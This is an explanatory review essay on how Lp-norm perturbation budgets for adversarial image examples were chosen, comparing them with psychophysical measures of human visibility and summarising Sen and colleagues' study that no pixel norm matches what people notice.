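# Lp-norm perturbation budgets and the visibility of image changes to people

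## Pixel norms and detection thresholds

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model make a mistake. Much of the research uses photographs. For example, an attacker adds a faint pattern to a picture of a panda, and an image classifier (a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes) labels the result a gibbon, though a person may see no difference between the two pictures. To keep the alteration small, researchers limit how much the pixel values may change, and many treat any change within that limit as invisible.

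Vision scientists measure visibility differently, by showing patterns of varying strength and recording how often people detect them. They report results in units of contrast and visual angle, and these results depend on the pattern, the image beneath it, the screen and the viewer's task. Whether a limit on pixel values can substitute for such measurements is an empirical question, and readers need to understand both systems to interpret the evidence.

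### Images, perturbations and norms

A digital colour image is an array of whole numbers called code values. Each pixel has three, for red, green and blue, and each ranges from 0 to 255. An image of 32×32 pixels, the size used in the research dataset CIFAR-10, has 3,072 entries. An image of 224×224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers trained on the larger ImageNet collection, has 150,528. Subtracting the original image from the altered one, entry by entry, gives an array of the same shape, the perturbation δ.

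A norm reduces that array to a single number for its size. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the three that researchers use most, all from the Lp family:

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

- L0 is the number of entries that differ from zero. (The formula does not work at p = 0, so this is a convention.)
- L2 is ordinary Euclidean length, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²).
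- L-infinity is the largest single change, max(|δ₁|, …, |δₙ|), which the formula approaches as p grows.

Papers differ in how they count changes for L0. Carlini and Wagner count changed pixels, so a pixel whose red, green and blue values all change counts once. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) count changes to individual colour values in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, so the same pixel counts three times. The scale varies too. Sen and colleagues use the original code values, from 0 to 255, while Carlini and Wagner use a scale from 0 to 1, on which a grey pixel that goes from fully on to fully off changes by 1 instead of 255. Limits are usually written as fractions such as 8/255, which means 8 code values, or about 0.031 on the 0-to-1 scale.

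If a perturbation changes s entries by the same amount a, its Lp norm is a·s^(1/p). When every entry changes by 8 code values, the L2 norm is 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74, in the 32×32 image and 8/255 × √150,528, or about 12.2, in the 224×224 image. The norm is 7 times as large because the larger image has 49 times as many entries. Conversely, an L2 limit of 1.74 allows an even change of 8 code values in the small image but only about 1.1 in the large one. An L2 limit therefore means little without the image size, whereas an L-infinity limit allows the same change per entry at any size.

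The three norms can also rank the same perturbations quite differently, as a few cases on a 224×224 colour image show (L2 and L-infinity on the 0-to-1 scale):

| Perturbation | L0 (entries) | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every entry changes by 8 | 150,528 | 12.2 | 0.031 |
| A 7×7 block of pixels goes from black to white | 147 | 12.1 | 1 |
| One entry changes by 8 | 1 | 0.031 | 0.031 |

A faint change across the whole picture can have almost the same L2 norm as a small white square. It has the same L-infinity norm as an equally faint change to one colour channel of one pixel.

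### Why attackers get a budget

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) adopt the broadest definition of an adversarial example, which covers any input that an attacker designed to make a model err and sets no limit on the size of the change. They also observe that much of the literature uses the term more narrowly, for a small perturbation of an image that the model had classified correctly. Carlini and Wagner formalize this narrower sense. Given an image x and a wrong class t, the attacker looks for an image x′ that is close to x and that the model assigns to t.

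An adversarial image must stay close to the original so that the original label remains correct. Without a limit, an attacker could replace a photograph of a panda with one of a gibbon, and a model that answered "gibbon" would be right. Researchers also use the limit as a proxy for whether people can see the change. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) describes early examples on ImageNet as so close to their originals that the differences were "indistinguishable to the human eye", and Gilmer and colleagues found that many later papers assume the attacker must be stealthy.

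Requiring that a perturbation be invisible to people is different from requiring that they still recognise the image's original class. A watermark across a photograph of a dog is visible, but the picture is still recognisably of a dog. Writers often conflate the two requirements. For example, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US standards agency's guide to the field, says in a single sentence that the perturbation might be too small for a human to observe and that humans still recognise the original class.

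In the standard setup, as Gilmer and colleagues describe it, the attacker receives an image x with correct label y and looks for the perturbation that does the most damage within the limit:

maximise Loss(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

The loss is a number that rises as the model's output moves away from the correct label, and ε is the budget. With L-infinity, every entry may move by up to ε, and attacks tend to use all of this allowance. The fast gradient sign method, an early and very quick attack, works out whether raising or lowering each entry would increase the loss, then shifts all the entries at once by ε. The worked example above moves every entry by 8, so it is close to what this attack does at 8/255, one of the standard budgets, though an entry already near 0 or 255 may have less room to move.

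### A threshold is a point on a curve

Now for the human side. Suppose an experimenter shows someone a faint pattern many times, at a range of strengths. At the weakest strengths the person does no better than guessing, and at the strongest they are nearly always right. In between, success climbs gradually, and the same person will detect the same pattern on one trial and miss it on the next. Psychologists call this curve the psychometric function. *Applying the Model-Comparison Approach to Test Specific Research Hypotheses in Psychophysical Research* gives a common formula for it:

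ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ)·F(x)

Here x is the strength of the pattern and F is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The guess rate γ sets the floor. The lapse rate λ lowers the ceiling to account for errors unrelated to the pattern, such as a slip of the finger.

The detection threshold is the strength at which this curve reaches a success rate chosen by convention. *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds* uses 75% correct. ModelFest, a shared project to collect detection thresholds for a standard set of patterns, used 84%. Under either convention, people detect a change at threshold quite often, and they can detect one somewhat below it more often than chance would allow. A change below threshold is therefore not necessarily invisible, although people often use the two terms interchangeably.

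A related term is the just-noticeable difference, the smallest change from a given starting image that an observer notices. Sen and colleagues measured it directly by having participants press a key to strengthen a perturbation step by step until the picture looked just noticeably different from the original. This method is quick, but each participant must decide what counts as noticing.

In a yes/no task, the observer sees one image per trial and says whether it contains the change. In a same/different task, they see two images, which are sometimes identical, and say whether they differ. In a two-interval forced-choice task, two displays appear one after the other, and the observer must pick the one that contains the target. *Psychophysical measurements in children*, which explains the method with sounds, notes that the target is equally likely to come first or second. Guessing therefore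 gives 50% correct, so the guess rate γ is 0.5 by design. In a yes/no task, γ depends on how often the observer says "yes" when the change is absent. *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures* sets γ to zero for yes/no tasks, which is convenient in a simulation, but real observers sometimes report changes that aren't there.

This is why a yes/no experiment needs trials without any change. The hit rate is the share of changed images that the observer calls changed, and the false-alarm rate is the share of unchanged images that they also call changed. Signal detection theory combines the two. It assumes that the evidence reaching an observer varies from trial to trial even when nothing is present, and that the observer says "yes" whenever the evidence passes some personal criterion. The sensitivity index d′ is the distance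 between the average evidence with and without the change, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

*Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which people were kept busy with one visual task, then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual. In one experiment, 71% of those shown an unexpected stimulus said yes, as did about 7.3% of those shown none. That gives a d′ of z(0.71) − z(0.073) = 0.55 + 1.45 = 2.0. Someone equally sensitive but less cautious about saying yes might have 84% hits and 16% false alarms, which is also a d′ of 2.0. But 71% hits with 50% false alarms would be a d′ of only 0.55, so a hit rate alone doesn't show how sensitive people are.

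The same study shows that people who report noticing nothing may still have seen something. In another of its experiments, 28.6% of participants said they had noticed nothing unusual when a red line had appeared. When asked which side it had been on, 63.6% of these people answered correctly, compared with 50% expected by chance. Each person contributed only one such trial, so the result applies to the group and cannot identify which individuals had seen something. Their attention was also elsewhere, unlike that of a person looking for flaws in a photograph. Still, the result is a good reason to be wary of claims that a change is invisible when they rest on people saying they saw no difference.

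Forced choice avoids most of this trouble because the observer compares two displays and does not have to decide how much evidence is enough. For an observer with no preference for either interval, the proportion correct equals Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z. By that formula, 75% correct corresponds to a d′ of about 0.95, and ModelFest's 84% to about 1.41. Two laboratories could therefore report thresholds for the same pattern using different criteria, one with a d′ about 50% higher than the other.

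### Contrast, visual angle and spatial frequency

The strength x in these experiments is usually contrast, the variation of light in a pattern relative to its mean level. The light itself is luminance, which a meter reads off the screen in candelas per square metre. Meese, Baker and Summers (2017), in *Perception of global image contrast involves transparent spatial filtering*, give the two most common definitions:

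Michelson contrast = (Lmax − Lmin) / (Lmax + Lmin)

Root-mean-square (RMS) contrast = standard deviation of luminance / mean luminance

Michelson contrast suits regular stripes but works badly for photographs because it depends only on the brightest and darkest points. When Meese and colleagues pasted a small high-contrast patch into a washed-out photograph, the photograph's Michelson contrast was 100%, the same as that of the full-contrast version. The two images had RMS contrasts of 10% and 27%. But when observers matched the overall contrast of checkered patterns, adding weak elements between stronger ones often made the whole pattern look lower in contrast, which RMS contrast does not predict. Papers also compute RMS contrast differently. *Photoreceptor-specific scene statistics reveal melanopic structure in natural environments*, for example, scales pixel values to a maximum of 1 and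 does not divide by the mean.

Two perturbations can be identical in all three pixel norms and still produce different contrast. For example, adding 8 to every entry of a plain grey image with code values of 128 makes it a little lighter but leaves its contrast at zero. Adding 8 to every second pixel and subtracting 8 from the rest makes the values alternate between 136 and 120. If luminance were proportional to code value, which it is not on ordinary screens, the contrast would then be 16/256, or about 6%, by either definition.

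The visibility of a pattern depends on its contrast and on its size at the eye, which is measured as visual angle, the angle it takes up in the viewer's field of view. A centimetre seen from 57 centimetres covers about one degree. Spatial frequency, the fineness of a pattern, is the number of light-dark cycles per degree. In the experiment by Meese and colleagues, observers sat 119 centimetres from a screen on which 48 pixels covered one degree. Each cycle of the pattern took 20 pixels, so its spatial frequency was 48/20, or 2.4 cycles per degree. At half the distance it would have been about 1.2. The contrast sensitivity function describes how the contrast people need to see a pattern varies with spatial frequency. A viewer who leans forward can therefore change the visibility of a perturbation while every pixel norm stays the same.

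### The claim under test

*Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) identifies the assumption behind most work on attacks and defences: that an Lp norm measures differences in roughly the way people perceive them. Sen and colleagues turned this into a hypothesis precise enough to test. It holds that there is some norm p and, for each starting image, some radius r, such that a typical observer notices a change if its norm reaches r and does not notice it otherwise. A benchmark with one fixed budget asks for more than that, since it uses the same radius for every image. Applied to such a budget, the claim has two halves:

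1. Every change inside the budget is invisible.
2. Every invisible change lies inside the budget.

A norm budget can allow changes that people would see, in which case a human inspector would catch some attacks that count as stealthy. It can also exclude changes that nobody would notice, in which case a model can withstand every perturbation within the budget and still be vulnerable to them. Either problem can occur without the other. The second is easy to demonstrate. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, point out that two images need not be close in norm to look alike, and *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of a slight rotation or shift. If a 224×224 RGB picture with values from 0 to 1 has one sharp vertical edge between black and white, shifting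 it sideways by one pixel produces an L-infinity norm of 1 and an L2 norm of about 26, more than double the L2 norm of changing every entry by 8/255.

The claim that small-norm perturbations are imperceptible has more defenders than the claim that imperceptible perturbations have small norms. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) describe the usual L2 and L-infinity limits as "near subsets" of the set of all imperceptible perturbations, which largely accepts the first claim and rejects the second. Gilmer and colleagues agree that perturbations with a small enough norm are indistinguishable from the original, but add that visibility also depends on how long the observer looks and how motivated they are to find a difference.

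It is difficult to choose an L-infinity budget such that people can't see any change within it but can see every change outside it. A budget below 1/255 meets the first condition trivially, because no 8-bit code value can change. A budget of 255/255 meets the second trivially, because every possible image is within it. A fixed budget such as 8/255 would have to meet both conditions on every image.

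## How the standard perturbation budgets were chosen

Research on adversarial images relies on a few common perturbation budgets. For CIFAR-10, researchers usually allow 8/255 in L-infinity or 0.5 in L2. For ImageNet, they often allow 4/255 in L-infinity, or up to 16/255 in work on attacks. For MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, the usual L-infinity budget is 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 77 code values. None of the papers that brought these numbers into use reports an experiment on whether people could detect the changes. Some justify their budgets on other grounds, while the rest give no reason.

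### Searching for the smallest change

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name, and they had no budget at all. For each image x and wrong label l, they looked for the smallest perturbation r that would do the job:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to the model assigning x + r to l, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1

They could not solve this exactly, so they used a standard optimisation method to approximate the answer. The size of the perturbation was therefore a result of the experiment. They reported it as a root-mean-square change, √(Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² / n), which is the L2 norm of the change divided by the square root of the number of entries.

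For 64 images and AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, the average change was 0.0065, or about 1.7 code values. MNIST models needed much larger changes, with an average of 0.058 to 0.14, or about 15 to 36 code values, to reduce their accuracy to zero, depending on the model. Szegedy and colleagues looked for small changes but did not require them to be imperceptible. They described the resulting perturbations as "hardly perceptible" and printed randomly chosen examples so that readers could judge for themselves.

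Later researchers mostly reversed the procedure by fixing the perturbation size first and counting how often the model failed, so someone had to choose the size.

### The precision of a stored image

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) offers a way to choose a perturbation budget based on the precision of the camera or file format. An 8-bit image cannot record differences smaller than one code value, so a classifier should give the same answer for two inputs if every entry differs by less than that.

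The paper then explains why such tiny changes could matter to a model. Suppose a simple linear model multiplies each of n entries by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts every entry by ε in whichever direction raises the total, the total grows by ε·m·n, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 entries, so shifting each by one code value, or 1/255, raises the total by about 590m. Moving about 590 entries of average weight across their full range would have the same effect, but here each entry moves by only the smallest possible step.

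"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" describes the panda perturbation's ε of 0.007 as the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after the model converts it to real numbers. On a 0-to-1 scale, 0.007 would be about 1.8 code values. On a scale from −1 to 1, one code value is about 0.0078, so the description fits better if the model used a range of roughly that width. On either scale, this budget is several times smaller than the ones that later became standard.

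The argument is about what a classifier should ignore and does not depend on human eyesight. Strictly, it covers only changes smaller than one code value, which rounding would remove. A change of one full code value survives when someone saves the image, and whether a person could see it on a real screen is a separate question.

### Whether people can still read the digit

The same paper uses a much larger budget for MNIST, 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 64 code values, which is too large to justify by precision. The justification, given in a footnote, is that the images are essentially binary, since each pixel records either ink or no ink. A classifier should therefore cope with values that vary within a range 0.5 wide, and people can read such images "without difficulty". This is an argument that the change preserves the label, not that it is invisible. For CIFAR-10 the paper uses 0.1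 without giving a reason. That number applies to preprocessed images, whose values have a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it does not translate directly into code values.

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) limits the number of changed pixels instead, which makes it an L0 budget. Its attack finds the pair of pixels that would most push the model towards a chosen wrong digit, turns both up to full intensity, and repeats until the model misclassifies the image or the attack reaches its limit. The paper set the limit at 14.5% of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image, based on how often the attack succeeded. The attack worked 97.1% of the time within that limit, and raising the limit further made little difference. Successful attacks changed only 4.02% of pixels on average, or about 32.

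The researchers also ran a study with people, which was unusual at the time. They recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them whether each image was a digit and, if so, which one.

- 74 participants saw unaltered images. They recognised 97.4% as digits and named 95.3% correctly.
- 184 participants saw 1,707 images with varying numbers of changed pixels. When the attack had changed less than 14.29% of the pixels, they recognised 95% as digits and named 90% correctly. Above that level, they named only 71% correctly.
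- 203 participants saw 5,355 images in which the strength of the change varied. They named 95% correctly overall, and about 90% when the change was at full strength.

These groups add up to 461 people, although the paper gives a total of 349. Perhaps some people took part more than once.

The 14.29% figure probably comes from the limit the researchers had already set for the attack, which was 14.5% of an image's 784 pixels, or 113.7 pixels. The attack changes two pixels at a time, so it can complete at most 56 rounds, which change 112 pixels, or 14.29% of the image. The researchers seem to have divided the images at this limit rather than finding the point at which people begin to misread digits.

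More importantly, nobody asked the participants whether an image had been altered. The paper infers that "humans cannot perceive the perturbation" from the fact that they still classify the digits correctly. But dozens of extra white dots can be obvious and still leave a 3 readable. The paper also notes that the changes seem harder to see when the attack darkens pixels than when it brightens them, which suggests that the researchers could see at least some of the brightened ones.

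### Changes that look like slight noise

The limit of 16/255 comes from *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, in which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed adversarial images and photographed them with a phone to see whether they would still fool a classifier. To decide how strong the perturbations should be, they first attacked an ImageNet model on all 50,000 validation images, with budgets from 2 to 128 code values.

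The fast gradient sign method halved the model's accuracy even at the smallest budgets. As the budget grew, accuracy changed little until about 32, then slowly fell to almost zero at 128. The paper notes that by that point the noise had made the images unrecognisable even to people. Attacks that took many small steps reduced accuracy more, with less visible changes.

Kurakin and colleagues kept to 16 or less from then on because the attacks still produced plenty of errors and the changes were "only perceived as a small noise (if perceived at all)". This is their own impression of the images, and they specify no observers, viewing distance or screen. It also allows that people might see the noise. They set a higher standard in their introduction, where they describe an adversarial example as "perceptually indistinguishable" from the original.

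Choosing a larger ε makes an error more likely but also makes the change easier for a person to detect, according to the guide to the fast gradient sign method in the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016).

In 2017, the three researchers helped run a public contest at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules. The organisers divided the images into batches of 100 and gave each batch a budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16 code values, picked at random. Their software trimmed any change that exceeded the budget. The rules don't include a reason for these four values, though the largest matches the earlier limit.

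Entrants had little reason to question the numbers. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), which describes the winning attacks, says only that the organisers had specified the range. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) describes the winning defence, which was trained on 14 kinds of attack, all run at a budget of 16.

### Training against 8/255

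The most influential budget for CIFAR-10 came from a paper on defences, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). It popularised a strong form of adversarial training, in which the model learns from the most damaging perturbations that an attack can find within the budget. Mądry and colleagues wanted the allowed perturbations to capture "perceptual similarity between images". They used the L-infinity norm, which they said others had studied as a natural choice, and called for better measures of similarity in future work.

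"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" set the budget to 0.3 for MNIST, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, and to 8 for CIFAR-10, on a scale of 0 to 255, without explaining either choice. The MNIST budget is larger than the one justified in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples", which argued that because each MNIST pixel roughly encodes ink or no ink, a classifier should tolerate changes of up to 0.25 in either direction.

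Mądry and colleagues give one upper limit. An attacker who can change every value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey, which no classifier could be expected to recognise. They used this to dismiss an earlier result of 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7. The limit rules out absurdly large budgets, but at about 128 code values it is too high to help anyone choose between 4, 8 and 16.

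The difficulty of the task may have influenced the choice of budgets. In "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks", the MNIST model kept 89.3% accuracy at 0.3 under the strongest attacks tested, while the CIFAR-10 model kept 45.8% at 8/255. A budget at which models get about half the images right is convenient for research because it leaves room for both better defences and better attacks. The paper does not give this as a reason, so it is only a guess.

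A year later, the numbers were still not settled. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), which follows the same training method, uses 4/255 as its default for CIFAR-10 and 0.005, or about 1.3 code values, for a simplified version of ImageNet. The simplification was itself a response to difficulty, as adversarial training on the full dataset was too demanding. The paper also reports how much the choice of budget matters on CIFAR-10:

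| Budget for training and testing | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.6% | 69.9% |
| 4/255 | 86.5% | 57.8% |
| 8/255 | 79.6% | 41.9% |

The paper used much larger budgets, including 32/255 for CIFAR-10, to produce changes that readers could see in print. It says that perturbations of this size could change an image's true class, which would make it impossible to train against them. But its list of larger budgets also includes 0.3 for MNIST, the same value it uses for ordinary training. Deciding which budgets preserve the label was evidently still a rough judgement.

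### Scaling an L2 budget with image size

A fixed L2 budget is stricter for larger images, so *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019) scales its budgets with image size. It starts from 0.5 for CIFAR-10, a benchmark value it calls "relatively standard", and increases the budget roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of entries in the image.

For a 224×224 image, the CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5 is multiplied by 7, which gives 3.5. The paper uses 3.5 for simplified ImageNet and 3 for the full dataset. It acknowledges that these values were chosen loosely. The researchers lacked the computing power to compare many values, and they found that doubling the CIFAR-10 budget to 1.0 gave almost the same results for generating images, their purpose.

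The scaling keeps the root-mean-square change per entry constant:

- 32×32: 0.5/√3,072 = 0.0090, or 2.3 code values
- 224×224: 3.5/√150,528 = 0.0090, or 2.3 code values

It also works for enlargement. If someone enlarges a 32×32 picture and its perturbation by turning each pixel into a 7×7 block, the L2 norm of the perturbation rises by exactly a factor of 7. The two versions look the same when shown at the same physical size, and both stay within their budgets.

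But the larger image can also hold perturbations that the smaller one can't, and these may be more or less visible. For example, a pattern that makes alternating pixel columns lighter and darker by 2.3 code values has 16 cycles across the smaller image and 112 across the larger one. If both images span 8 degrees of the viewer's visual field, the spatial frequencies are 2 and 14 cycles per degree, and people are not equally sensitive to the two.

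An attacker can also concentrate the change in a few pixels. Changing one pixel from black to white uses an L2 norm of √3, or about 1.73, which is far over the CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5. In the larger image, a budget of 3.5 is enough to change a 2×2 square from black to white, since √12 is about 3.46. Square-root scaling keeps the average squared change per pixel the same, but visibility also depends on where the change goes and what pattern it makes.

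### Fixed budgets on a public leaderboard

Once a budget is in use, researchers have good reason to keep it, because comparing methods fairly requires everyone to use the same one. Mądry and colleagues, who invited others to attack their models, found that the MNIST model's accuracy dropped sharply soon after the budget exceeded the one used in training. An attacker who used a larger budget would therefore get a more impressive result without having a better attack.

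RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defences, formalised the standard budgets. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set them at 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes), and at 4/255 in L-infinity for ImageNet. They say they rely on thresholds "established in the literature", which are meant to be small enough that the true label stays the same. They also contrast these perturbations with ordinary image corruptions such as blur, which they call "not imperceptible". The leaderboard thus inherited the budgets along with the assumptions that the changes keep the label and that people can't see them.

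The two CIFAR-10 budgets also differ considerably. Changing every entry by 8/255, the L-infinity limit, gives an L2 norm of 1.74, about three and a half times the L2 budget. But the L2 budget lets an attacker change a single entry by 127 code values, about 16 times the L-infinity limit. At most one of the two budgets could therefore match what people can see.

For ImageNet, Croce and colleagues apply 4/255 to every model regardless of image size, because an L-infinity limit applies to each entry separately. They do not explain why this is half the CIFAR-10 budget, though difficulty is again a plausible reason. Even with the smaller budget, the best ImageNet model they list had a robust accuracy of 38%, compared with 67% for the best CIFAR-10 model.

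The reasons behind the main budgets are a mixed collection:

| Dataset and norm | Budget | Source | Reason given for the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, L-infinity | 0.007 | *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* | Smallest step in an 8-bit image |
| MNIST, L-infinity | 0.25 | *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* | People can still read the digits |
| MNIST, L0 | 14.5% of pixels | *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* | A higher limit barely helps the attack |
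| ImageNet, L-infinity | Up to 16/255 | Kurakin and colleagues | Looks like slight noise, and attacks succeed |
| MNIST, L-infinity | 0.3 | Mądry and colleagues | None |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues | None |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.5 | *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* | Already a standard value |
| ImageNet, L2 | 3 | *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* | Scaled up from CIFAR-10 |
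| ImageNet, L-infinity | 4/255 | Croce and colleagues | Established in earlier work |

Only two of these values, 0.25 for MNIST and 16/255 for ImageNet, are based directly on how the altered images look to people, and in both cases the researchers relied on their own impressions. The leaderboard did not adopt 0.007, the value with the clearest technical justification.

Those budgets are still in use. *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of robust models with ordinary ones, describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness. Researchers who want their CIFAR-10 defence to appear on its L-infinity leaderboard have to use a budget of 8/255, which was introduced in 2017 as a training setting without explanation.

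## Perturbations of equal norm that people see differently

Here are three ways to alter a 224×224 colour photograph that has a small patch of pure black in it:

- Every entry goes up or down by 8 code values, at random.
- Every entry goes up by 8, so the whole picture becomes slightly lighter.
- A 7×7 block of pixels inside the black patch turns white.

If we ignore entries that can't change because they are already at the limit of their range, all three changes have an L2 norm of about 12 on the 0-to-1 scale. An L2 budget of 12.2 would allow them all, but they would look quite different. The first adds a fine grain, which might be visible in a clear sky but not in a lawn. The second would be hard to spot without the original for comparison. The third puts a white square on a black background, where almost anyone would see it.

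The white square has a different L-infinity norm from the other two perturbations, but the grain and the lighter picture have the same Lp norm for every p. The formula uses only the absolute size of each entry's change, so flipping the signs of a perturbation or shuffling its entries around the image leaves all of its norms unchanged.

Choosing a different p only changes how much the number of altered entries counts relative to the size of each alteration. In L1, lightening the picture is about 32 times as large a change as adding the white square. In L2, the two changes are almost equal. In L3, the square is about 3 times as large a change, and in L-infinity about 32 times.

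### A test of every norm at once

Sen and colleagues surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms. About half of those did so because earlier papers had, a fifth assumed without evidence that norms match human perception, and the rest gave no justification. Sharif and colleagues had already tested three norms by asking people to name the class of altered images. Sen and colleagues instead looked for the point where people first notice a change, which can come long before they misread the image.

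They hypothesized that, for some p, people start to notice a change when its Lp norm reaches a certain radius, which can differ between images. Testing values of p one at a time could never rule out every p, so they used perturbations that change s entries by the same amount a, which gives a norm of a·s^(1/p). If two perturbations change the same number of entries, their norms are equal only when their values of a are equal, whatever p is. So if people start to notice one at a = 37 and the other at a = 62, the hypothesis fails for every p, whatever the radius is.

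The researchers used three photographs that often appear in papers on adversarial examples: a panda, a macaw and a cat. At 299×299 pixels, each had 268,203 entries. They designed eight perturbations:

| Entries changed | Where the changes are |
|---|---|
| 1 | Red value of the centre pixel |
| 1 | Red value of a random pixel |
| 288 | Red values of 288 random pixels |
| 288 | Red values of 288 pixels around the animal's eyes |
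| 288 | All three values of 96 random pixels |
| 288 | All three values in an 8×12 rectangle at the centre |
| 30,603 | All three values in a 101×101 square at the centre |
| 268,203 | The whole image |

In each case they raised entries below 128 and lowered the rest, so that every entry could move by up to 128. They also included two real attacks on Inception V3, an ImageNet classifier: the one-step fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent, which takes many steps.

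Sen and colleagues recruited 68 people through Mechanical Turk. Each person completed 30 trials, one for every combination of photograph and perturbation, using the arrow keys to adjust the perturbation until it was just noticeable. For the eight designed perturbations, they could give up if they still saw nothing at a = 128.

Four extra trials checked whether people were paying attention. In these, the picture suddenly became very noisy at step 20, and anyone who submitted before step 18 or after step 22 was excluded from the study. Only 42 of the 68 people passed all four.

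### Medians that no norm can reconcile

If a norm matched human perception, all the just-noticeable versions of a photograph would have roughly the same norm. The medians, in code values, were far apart:

| Measure | Image | Lower median | Higher median |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Panda | 8,928 (96 random pixels) | 1,068,581 (one-step attack) |
| L2 | Macaw | 1,049 (many-step attack) | 4,402 (whole image) |
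| L-infinity | Cat | 12 (101×101 square) | 35 (8×12 rectangle) |
| Change per entry, 288 entries | Cat | 37 (red, around the eyes) | 62 (red, scattered) |
| Change per entry, 288 entries | Panda | 31 (all colours, 96 pixels) | 57.5 (red only, 288 pixels) |

The first three rows are evidence against L1, L2 and L-infinity separately. L0 fails without any calculation, because each designed perturbation changes a fixed number of entries and so keeps the same L0 norm as it goes from invisible to visible.

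The last two rows rule out every other p. People noticed changes around the cat's eyes much sooner than equally large changes scattered over the picture, probably because they were looking at the eyes. On the panda, they noticed changes to all three colour values of 96 pixels sooner than changes to the red values of 288 pixels. All of these differences were statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The pairs seem to have been chosen partly because their results differed, which weakens the correction somewhat, but the differences are large.

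Sen and colleagues then looked for the norm that best matched human judgements. They divided each norm by the norm of the photograph itself, to put different values of p on a common scale, and compared how widely the results varied across people and perturbations. The results for L3 varied least. This may not be a coincidence, since models of how human vision pools small local signals use similar exponents.

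For the panda image, L3 roughly predicts when people notice a change to a square, but not when they notice a change to the whole image. The median person noticed the change to 96 random pixels at 31 code values per entry. If visibility depended only on the L3 norm, the median would be 31 × (288/30,603)^(1/3), or about 6.5, for the 101×101 square and 31 × (288/268,203)^(1/3), or about 3.2, for the whole image. The actual medians were 6 for the square and 9.5 for the whole image.

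No choice of p would make the norm match what people noticed. If a norm with finite p predicted visibility, people would notice a smaller change per entry when more entries changed, and if L-infinity did, the number of entries would make no difference. But people needed a larger change per entry to notice a change to the whole image than to notice a change to the square. Sen and colleagues suggest that the edges of the square stood out against the black-and-white panda. The whole-image change has no such edges and makes dark areas lighter and light areas darker, so the picture looks a little washed out.

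*Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), the published version of the study, summarises the mismatch differently. For each photograph, it divides the largest median norm at which people noticed a change by the smallest, a ratio that would be 1 for a perfect measure.

| Image | L2 | L3 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
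| Panda | 142.6 | 17.8 | 14 |
| Macaw | 95.7 | 11.9 | 14.3 |
| Cat | 89.7 | 11.2 | 14 |

L3 does best on two photographs and L-infinity on the third, so the case for p = 3 is not very strong. The L2 and L3 ratios also depend on the perturbations of a single entry, which participants failed to notice in about half of the trials, and this table leaves those trials out. When the researchers included them and used the first quartile instead of the median, the ratios changed considerably, but L3 still came first on the macaw and cat and L-infinity on the panda. They also tested several measures other than pixel norms, and none gave a ratio close to 1.

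### Both kinds of error at 8/255

The one-step attack on the panda has an L1 norm of 1,068,581 over 268,203 entries, which is an average change of 3.98, or about 4 code values, per entry. The attack changes almost every entry by the same amount, so its L-infinity norm is also about 4, as the published version confirms. That is half of the common 8/255 budget and equal to the budget that RobustBench uses for ImageNet.

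The whole-image change to the panda, which makes it look washed out, also moves every entry by an equal amount, but people did not notice it until its strength reached 9.5. They could see the attack's pattern at less than half that strength, although at any given strength the two perturbations have nearly identical norms for every p.

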